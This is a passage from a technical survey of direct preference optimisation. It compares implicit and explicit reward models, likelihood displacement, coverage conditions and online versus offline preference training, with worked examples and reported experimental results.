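The first term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The second subtracts the probability of the new response's token in the training context, and the third subtracts the probability of the training token in the new context. The last term sums over the whole vocabulary and is large when the model gives high probability to the same tokens in both contexts.

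Suppose the chosen response has the token "yes" at some position. In both contexts, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.2 thinly over many other tokens. The last term is then about 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34.

| Token in the new response | Match | Probability of the new token | Probability of "yes" | Expected overlap | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
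| yes | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| certainly | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.34 | −0.46 |

The contexts are equally similar in both rows, but the update raises the reward for "yes" and lowers it for "certainly". The probabilities at a position must add up to one, so synonyms compete for probability. The coefficient is most negative when each token is a likely substitute for the other, which is when the two responses mean the same thing. For a rejected response the signs reverse, so an update that lowers the reward for "no" can raise it for "nope".

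Here, probability may shift to the chosen response from other ways of saying the same thing. This differs from likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response itself loses probability.

### Tokens that never appeared in training

Razin and colleagues prove a sharper result by assuming that training leaves the hidden representations fixed, that every training response is a single token, and that each kind of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly. With a small enough learning rate, both rewards learn to rank those pairs correctly. But on new pairs made of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate, however long training lasts.

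With one-token responses, each training pair changes only the weights of its own two tokens. A token that was never a training response keeps its original weights, so the implicit rewards of two such tokens stay equal. Ties count as half correct, so accuracy on these pairs is 50%.

The explicit reward has a single list of weights, which every training pair updates. With enough training, it correctly ranks every new pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the direction that divides the chosen representations from the rejected ones with the widest possible margin. If the representations do not capture the relevant distinction, the explicit reward may still do no better than guessing.

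The theorem describes an extreme case. In real data, responses have many tokens, most of which also occur in the training set, and training also changes the representations. These differences add terms to both update equations, and Razin and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the added terms do not cancel the effect. They also cite an earlier proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

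### Paraphrased statements of agreement

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected responses that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models. This time they trained all the parameters, including those that produce the representations.

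Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward ranked them correctly for 2.2% of the training prompts and 1.9% of the new ones.

That is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward consistently favoured disagreement. Competition between synonyms could produce this reversal, but the choice of paraphrases probably contributed. Two of the four rejected responses in training began with "My", and so did both paraphrases of agreement. DPO would make "My" a less likely opening, which would lower the implicit reward of both paraphrases. The reward still depends on exact tokens here, but most paraphrases would not share an opening word with the rejected responses.

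### Chat and maths data

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained one set of rewards on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect maths solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers also tested the rewards on the maths and code sections of *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six models, with three training runs each.

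| Training data | Test data | Kind of shift | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Token-level | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | Token-level | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | Token-level | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
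| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | Token-level | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, all four versions | Domain | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward averaged 66.5% under token-level shifts and the implicit reward averaged 60.2%. Under domain shifts, the implicit reward was higher, at 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit reward. The pattern was the same at lower and higher learning rates and values of $\beta$.

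The token-level results support the theory less clearly than these averages suggest. The implicit reward was already 10.6 points behind on the unmodified UltraFeedback test. Paraphrasing hurt both rewards about equally, so the difference barely changed, at 10.8 points. Translation changes almost every token, but it narrowed the difference to 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish. Razin and colleagues attribute the initial difference to ordinary test responses already resembling training responses in meaning but not in wording. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why translation narrowed the difference.

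Lin and colleagues also did not find such a large difference on unmodified UltraFeedback responses, where the implicit reward was less than 2 points behind. They trained on roughly 100,000 pairs, about 50 times as many as Razin and colleagues. This may explain the smaller difference, because a larger dataset contains more ways of wording a good answer, but the models and training settings also differed.

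Explicit and implicit reward models trained on RewardMATH were equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, but on RewardBench maths the explicit one reached 98.8% and the implicit one did little better than guessing. Razin and colleagues count this as a token-level shift because both datasets contain maths solutions. But RewardBench maths is not a reworded version of RewardMATH, so the solutions may differ in more than wording.

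### Checking an answer and producing one

A rival explanation is that a DPO model might have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, because it raises the probability of whatever it rewards. An explicit reward model only has to recognise them. If writing good responses is harder than recognising them, the DPO model's implicit reward should be less accurate.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank correct responses above incorrect ones and still rarely generate a correct one. Suppose correct responses must have a reward at least $\delta$ higher than incorrect ones. A model can meet this requirement by tilting the reference model towards correct responses, as in the DPO derivation, which multiplies their probability by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$ and the reference model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, the new model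 ranks every pair correctly but writes a correct response less than three times in a billion.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each training prompt described a network of 10 points. The chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response listed the points in an order that did not form a valid route.

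After training on 1,000 networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new networks and the explicit reward was 98.0% accurate. But when the researchers asked the model with the implicit reward to write one route for each network, none of its routes were valid, even for the networks it had trained on. The implicit reward therefore identified correct answers at least as well as the explicit one, even though the model could not write them.

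They also ruled out two smaller differences between the rewards as explanations, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An implicit reward uses representations from every position in the response, so they built an explicit model that averaged over all positions. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they tried an implicit reward without that subtraction. The pattern stayed the same in both cases.

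Another comparison supports their account more directly. They trained models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but always of the same token, whatever the response's wording. After UltraFeedback training, it scored 66.6% under token-level shifts, almost the same as the explicit reward.

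### Benchmarks that favour either reward

The implicit reward is sometimes more accurate than the explicit one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in Tülu, a family of open models, using four preference datasets, and the implicit reward was more accurate on all four. Its lead ranged from 2 points after training on Anthropic's data (62.1% against 60.1%) to 5.3 points after training on Chatbot Arena (57.5% against 52.2%).

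GPT-4o wrote most of the responses in the RM-Bench pairs, and the rejected ones often contain only a subtle error. In one example, an explanation of Schrödinger's cat has "entanglement" where it should have "superposition". A reward that changes sharply with a single word could do well on such pairs, though the RM-Bench experiments did not test this.

The implicit reward's lead on RM-Bench also depended on using the reference model. When Liu and colleagues scored responses by the DPO model's probabilities alone, accuracy fell to between 44.6% and 54.4%, below the explicit reward on all four datasets. *RewardBench* reports a similar loss without the reference model, and accuracy near chance when a similar model replaced it. In both cases, the evaluators removed or replaced the reference model after the DPO model had trained with it. Razin and colleagues trained a reward without a reference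 from the start, which may be why leaving it out made little difference in their test.

The explicit reward model did better than the DPO model on a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Zhou and Li wrote four responses in different styles to the same request, then prompts that each suited one of them. For example, a formal, terse definition of armed robbery suits a request for a legal definition, while a chatty one suits a request for a definition to use in a workshop for teenagers. Among Tülu 3 models with 8 billion parameters, the explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. When choosing among all four responses, the explicit reward model picked the right one 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

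### Domain shift and news summaries

Reliance on exact wording does not by itself explain why DPO models win less often on news than on forum posts. The change from forum posts to news is a domain shift, and in experiments by Razin and colleagues, implicit rewards did as well as or better than explicit ones under domain shift. They leave explaining this advantage to future work.

The advantage in the averages also comes entirely from RewardBench's maths and code sections. On RewardMATH, the two rewards trained on UltraFeedback were level. After maths training, both scored slightly below 50% on the chat data, no better than chance.

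Lin and colleagues got opposite results with different training data on RewardBench's reasoning section, which also consists of maths and code. With Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. When the same model was trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit one 62.0%.

They also trained Gemma-2B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on preferences between summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one. But in the comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, PPO and GRPO, which trained with explicit reward models, barely beat DPO on news, so any disadvantage of the implicit reward hardly affected the summaries there.

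### Ranking responses and writing them

Accuracy measures how well a reward ranks supplied responses, not the quality of the model's own answers, which are all that users see. If training moves probability from "certainly" to "yes", the implicit reward of "certainly" falls and the model may rank it below "nope", but it will usually answer "yes", which is just as good. The reverse happened in the Hamiltonian-cycle test, where the model ranked responses almost perfectly but wrote no correct answers.

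Ranking errors do affect the text a model writes if developers use the implicit reward to label new training data. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt and then trains with DPO on the pair with the highest and lowest rewards. They started from Gemma-2B and measured its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

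| Stage | Explicit reward as labeller (%) | Implicit reward as labeller (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| After DPO on UltraFeedback | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| After one further round | 13.56 | 11.02 |
| After two further rounds | 13.86 | 11.13 |

The explicit reward added 3.8 points over the two rounds, and the implicit reward added 1.0. Both runs started from the same DPO model, so the experiment compares the two rewards as ways to label data, not ordinary DPO with reinforcement learning.

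Even for explicit reward models, accuracy only roughly predicts how well a language model trained on them will perform. Liu and colleagues compared four such reward models with the language models trained on them using PPO. Across tests of maths, code and safety, the language models' performance had a correlation of 0.55 with reward model accuracy on RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 with accuracy on RewardBench (p = 0.51).

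## Probability that moves to responses missing from the data

A DPO model can rank the two responses in a training pair correctly and still generate neither. The loss constrains only their relative probabilities, so both probabilities can fall. Other responses, good or bad, then become more likely.

### A lower loss with a worse model

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: the chosen one, the rejected one, and one that is worse than both and missing from the data. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. The table shows two models that fit the pair equally well. The win rates assume that the judge always prefers the better response and splits ties evenly.

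| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rejected response | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Missing bad response | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 50% | 25% | 68% |

In both trained models, the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the margin is ln 10 and the loss is 0.095. But model A writes the bad response 78% of the time, and a model that wrote it 99% of the time could have the same loss.

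Online training could correct model A, provided that the reward model gave the bad response a low score.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that a lower DPO loss does not always mean a higher win rate. In one counterexample, which works like model A, the reference model writes only two responses. The trained model ranks these correctly but mostly writes a third, much worse one. The preference pairs come from the reference model itself, so collecting on-policy data before training is not enough to prevent the problem.

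Even with fresh samples throughout training, a lower loss would not always mean a higher win rate. In another example from Zhang and Ranganath, response a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, and the starting model writes a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A model with probabilities 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33 has a loss of 0.59 and a win rate of 69% against the starting model. A model with probabilities 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01 has a higher loss, 0.64, but a win rate of 70%. Its loss is higher partly because it is far too confident that b beats c. This mismatch is far smaller than the one between models A and B, but Zhang and Ranganath still recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

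### Why the chosen response can lose probability

The loss does not favour model A or model B, so the outcome depends on how the model's parameters link the responses. If each response had its own adjustable score, every gradient step would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so the chosen response would never lose probability. Starting from the reference model in the table, training would give probabilities of about 0.79, 0.08 and 0.13, almost the same as model B. In a language model, however, the responses share parameters, and researchers have repeatedly seen the probability of chosen responses fall while the loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement.

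Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three connected effects: the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing those responses, and probability disperses to unseen ones. They compare the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$. This factor is 10 in model A, and it grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

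This comparison overstates the imbalance. Training adjusts parameters, not probabilities directly, and the DPO gradient gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, 0.091 each in model A. The derivatives differ only because one divides this weight by 0.2 and the other by 0.02. Yan and colleagues show that the gradients have a similar scale for single tokens. Their explanation for the falling chosen probability therefore rests mainly on the tokens and patterns that chosen and rejected responses often share, because suppressing one response also suppresses the other.

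One demonstration used a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely, and the two unseen responses gained probability. This took hundreds of passes through the data, whereas DPO training on a language model often makes only one.

Razin and colleagues also explain which responses gain probability. In a simple example, a model can only shift probability along a scale of negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", it has to shift probability towards "Yes". If "No" and "Never" start at 0.4 each and "Yes" at 0.2, a shift of one unit multiplies "Yes" by $e$, "No" by $1/e$ and "Never" by $1/e^2$. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.73 for "Yes", 0.20 for "No" and 0.07 for "Never", and the loss has fallen from 0.693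 to 0.313.

In a real model, let $W_z$ be the list of weights for token $z$. For a pair of single-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of any other token grows at a rate proportional to

$$W_z\cdot(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l})$$

plus a term that is the same for all those tokens. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, their shared meaning largely cancels in the difference. What remains may point towards a token with the opposite meaning. The proof treats the hidden representations as freely adjustable, which they are not in practice.

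The researchers tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with a single token for each response. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
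| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

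The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so the shift is harmless when only they gain probability. This happened when the chosen and rejected responses had opposite meanings, but when the meanings were similar, some of the probability went to tokens that contradict the chosen response.

### Similar pairs in real preference data

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden representations over all token positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

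$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-H_w\cdot H_w$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses' log-probability fell, except in the lowest-scoring set, where it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the fall.

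The score also depends on the lengths of the two responses. If every inner product between representations were 1, a 50-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one would score 50 × 100 − 50 × 50 = 2,500. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −5,000. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version when they filtered data.

UltraFeedback contains some pairs whose two responses are identical or nearly so. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found one in which both responses are the single word "Female". They propose multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the losses in the three-response example would no longer be equal, at 0.127 for model A and 0.111 for model B. The drawback is a smaller margin between chosen and rejected responses. They estimated that, compared with ordinary DPO, one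 training step with this change would raise the chosen response's probability in 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs and reduce the margin in 82%.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Likelihood displacement did serious damage when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or as compliant, and refusals always ranked above compliant answers. Because both models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and in those pairs a reward model chose the preferred response.

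DPO had the opposite of its intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness. The training responses were also on-policy, so using on-policy data alone does not prevent displacement.

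Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less. Using human-labelled responses from a diverse set of models was another solution, and the chosen responses in these pairs became more likely.

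This is an unusually bad case for DPO, because both responses in most pairs were refusals. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may be harmless in much ordinary preference training.

### When the missing response is better

Both recorded responses should lose probability if a better one is missing from the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses equally spaced along a line. The printed reward weights are in the wrong order for the paper's conclusion, and correcting the order gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The data compare only the first two responses.

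If the model's log-probabilities are linear along this line, DPO raises the chosen response's log-probability by 4.5 relative to the rejected one, and the next response along the line gains another 4.5. Starting from equal probabilities with $\beta$ at 1, the best response rises from 33% to 99% although it never appeared in the data, while the chosen response falls from 33% to 1%. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" extrapolates in the same way, but it moves probability to "Yes", which means the opposite.

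Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses, with preference data on only 50 of them. Both DPO and an online method lowered the average probability of the preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was missing from the data. A drop in the probability of preferred responses can therefore happen in online training too, and it does not prove that training did harm.

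### The coverage condition

Song and colleagues derive a condition under which DPO should come close to the best policy, assuming that the recorded responses come from the reference model. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy $\pi$ the model could become, every response, and every prompt that the source distribution can produce. Anything the model might learn to write must already have a reasonable chance of appearing in the data. If the implicit reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is then at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

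Without coverage, a very small error can cause failure. Suppose the reference model divides its probability between two responses and gives a third zero probability. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and both implicit rewards are 0.01 too low, each of the two responses has a probability 9.5% below its ideal value. The third response gets the remaining 9.5%, which makes the KL penalty in the RLHF objective infinite because the reference model gives that response zero probability.

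Online training needs only local coverage, which means the ratio is bounded for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. It can keep the model within that divergence because it measures drift on the model's own responses. If all scores from the reward model lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference model.

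For a real language model, both guarantees are weak. A response with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ raises $C$ to $10^{30}$ if the trained model could learn to write it every time. The local constant can also be enormous. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence can reach 20, which is enough for one response's probability to rise to one half from a value roughly $10^{17}$ times lower. The theorems show a weakness in offline training but not how much damage it does.

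Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding a KL penalty, measured on the model's own responses, to the DPO loss. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), needs no reward model or new labels. In the three-response example, the penalty would be smaller for model B, whose divergence from the reference model is 0.36, than for model A, whose divergence is 0.86.

On Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs, HyPO raised the win rate over DPO's from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. These results support the view that uncontrolled drift hurts DPO, but HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO. HyPO's penalty does not distinguish good new responses from bad ones, while a reward model might.

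### Preferences the model cannot represent

Coverage does not help if the model can't represent the preferences. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with a model whose single parameter, $\theta$, gives three responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the model can't adjust the probabilities of the first two independently.

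No value of $\theta$ fits all the preferences, so the result depends on which comparisons are most common in the data. The table shows the best fit to unlimited data at two extremes, with $\beta = 1$.

| Data | $\theta$ | First response (%) | Second response, best (%) | Third response (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2.00 |
| First compared with third | 1 | 66.5 | 9.0 | 24.5 | 1.85 |
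| First compared with second | −0.5 | 18.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 | 2.20 |

Training with DPO on the comparison between the first and third responses correctly teaches the model that the first is better, but it also makes the best response rarer and lowers the average reward. If RLHF used accurate rewards and the optimisation succeeded, it could not lower the average reward, because leaving the model unchanged would keep that average at 2 with no KL penalty.

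Gopalan and colleagues point out that the starting model satisfies global coverage with $C=3$, so coverage is not sufficient. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Song and colleagues, which also requires a small error in the implicit reward. Here, no value of $\theta$ makes that error small.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response. The corrections can account only for the part of the reward that would not affect the RLHF solution, to an approximation that is close when $\beta$ is large. In the example, the first two responses must therefore have the same correction. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards, which changes no preferences, leaves 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO can split these into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and corrections of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. This gives $\theta=-0.5$ whichever comparisons are most common, as long as the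 data contain enough of the others to determine the fit.

The argument applies less neatly to large language models, which usually have far more parameters than there are training responses. If the gradients of those responses' log-probabilities are linearly independent, the constraint holds exactly only when every correction is zero. AuxDPO replaces the constraint with a penalty, so it can use nonzero corrections, but the proof assumes the exact constraint.

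### New prompts and new domains

For a new prompt, every response is missing from the data. The worked examples each have only one prompt, so they do not cover this case. The coverage theorems apply to new prompts from the source distribution, such as another Reddit post, but not to prompts that would never occur in it, such as a news article.

Displacement carries over to new prompts from the same source. Razin and colleagues held out 15% of the unsafe requests, and refusal rates fell by similar amounts on these. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback and found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses also fell on test pairs. The lower refusal rates clearly show that the model's own answers got worse, but the lower probabilities on UltraFeedback don't show whether that happened there.

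Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on problems from the MATH dataset and averaged the results over MATH and SuperCLUE-Math, a benchmark they used only for testing. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of fully correct solutions was 32.2% before DPO. It rose to 37.1% when both responses in each pair came from the larger Baichuan2 model, which had similar training, and fell to 26.8% when both came from other sources. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the share rose with both kinds of pair, from 44.5% to 47.5% with the first and 46.6% with the second. Because the results are averaged, they don't show how much of any change occurred on SuperCLUE-Math.

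Gopalan and colleagues tested a clearer change of domain by training Llama3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measuring its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. For comparison, they trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from MMLU-Pro. Besides DPO and AuxDPO, they tested Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses a different loss on the same pairs, and DPO-Positive (DPOP), which penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability.

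| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback (%) | Trained on MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

DPO on UltraFeedback improved overall accuracy by less than 2 points. Accuracy fell from 38.06% to 32.55% on history and from 27.25% to 23.61% on law, but rose from 10.22% to 17.75% on engineering. AuxDPO led DPO by 12 points after training on UltraFeedback, compared with 5 points after training on MMLU-Pro. This difference would make sense if misspecification does more harm in a new domain, but the experiment did not measure misspecification or track where the probability went. DPOP's lead over DPO suggests that a penalty to protect the chosen responses helps, but IPO did nearly as well without one.

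Probability can also move to better responses in a new domain. In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO on Reddit preferences improved Llama's news summaries, so any probability the old summaries lost must have gone mostly to summaries the judge preferred.

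## Fixed data compared with the model's own samples

In the example with three responses, model A learned to write a bad response that was missing from its training data. If it sampled two new responses, there would be a 34% chance of getting the bad response and a better one. An accurate reward model would label the bad one as the loser, and training on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss would make it less likely. The weakness may therefore come from the fixed data rather than the loss.

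Running DPO on fresh samples from the model instead of a fixed dataset changes only the source of the responses, so comparing the two isolates the source's effect on generalisation. Comparing DPO with PPO or GRPO doesn't isolate that effect, because the loss changes too.

### DPO with fresh samples

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline, semi-online and online training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the training responses. In the online runs, the current model wrote them at every training step. In the semi-online runs, a copy of the model wrote them, and the researchers updated this copy every 5, 10 or 100 steps. In all the runs, a program checked answers to maths problems and a reward model scored responses to chat prompts.

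The table shows accuracy on two sets of maths problems and scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
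| DPO, copy updated every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO, which trains on fresh samples from the model, beat offline DPO on every benchmark and did about as well as GRPO, so the DPO loss was not the main limit on offline training. The difference between online and offline DPO was largest on AlpacaEval, where offline DPO gained 7.4 points and online DPO gained 30.8.

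The samples did not have to be completely fresh. In maths, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. In chat, updating it only every 100 steps made training unstable, probably because 32 steps already covered all 1,000 training prompts.

In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model during training. This lets a model drift further than it could with a fixed reference, so part of the gain may not come from using the model's own samples.

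*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for summaries of Reddit posts. One model generated new pairs in each of five rounds of DPO, while another made five passes over the pairs from the first round. The second model stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. Both began with on-policy data, so starting with the model's own samples was not enough to sustain improvement. Ordinary overfitting may explain some of the difference, because the second model trained repeatedly on the same examples.

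### Explanations tested in 2024

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tried to explain the advantage of online training. They trained models with 770 million parameters on four datasets of summaries, chats, and helpful or harmless dialogue, using the IPO loss both offline and online so that only the source of the responses differed. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the stored pairs in place of human judges. A smaller preference model, trained on those labels, evaluated the online samples.

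The smaller preference model learned from the same labelled pairs that the offline runs used. The online runs therefore had no extra information about the judge's preferences, so it is not obvious that online training should outperform offline training.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither could score higher just by moving further from it. As the divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for both. At the same divergence, the online models generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. They tried many hyperparameter settings for offline training and only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the result.

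They then tested several possible explanations for the gap, including that online training covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the unshuffled pairs would have repeated the online run exactly, but the model trained on shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the original data, except on the chat dataset. Coverage alone did not explain the gap, and the order of the responses mattered. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the later finding that semi-online training works.

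Low-quality stored responses did not explain the gap either. The researchers replaced them with responses from the final online models, which had very high win rates. Offline training on these pairs produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model. The new responses were unlike what the SFT model would write. Pairs in which the SFT model had written at least one response worked better.

A third possibility was that the offline models were poor at telling good responses from bad ones. They classified pairs less accurately than the separate preference models. But on the stored pairs they reached 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online models, which wrote better responses, stayed around or below 50%. Among the offline models, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. In a more extreme case, the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, a model ranked routes almost perfectly but could not write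 one.

Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair, and online training still did better than offline training except on chat. With this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage could explain the difference. Larger models, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly.

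Around the same time, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods, concentrating on better ways to implement PPO. Tang and colleagues note that this work also found on-policy sampling important. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on how well PPO is implemented, which is another reason to compare DPO trained on fixed data with DPO trained on the model's own samples.

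### The contribution of the reward model

Online DPO usually also has a separate reward model, which offline DPO lacks. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested how much this matters. They used Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters and dialogue prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences for both training and evaluation.

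Their iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt. The explicit reward model that labelled these responses was the same size as the language model and was trained on the same stored pairs as offline DPO.

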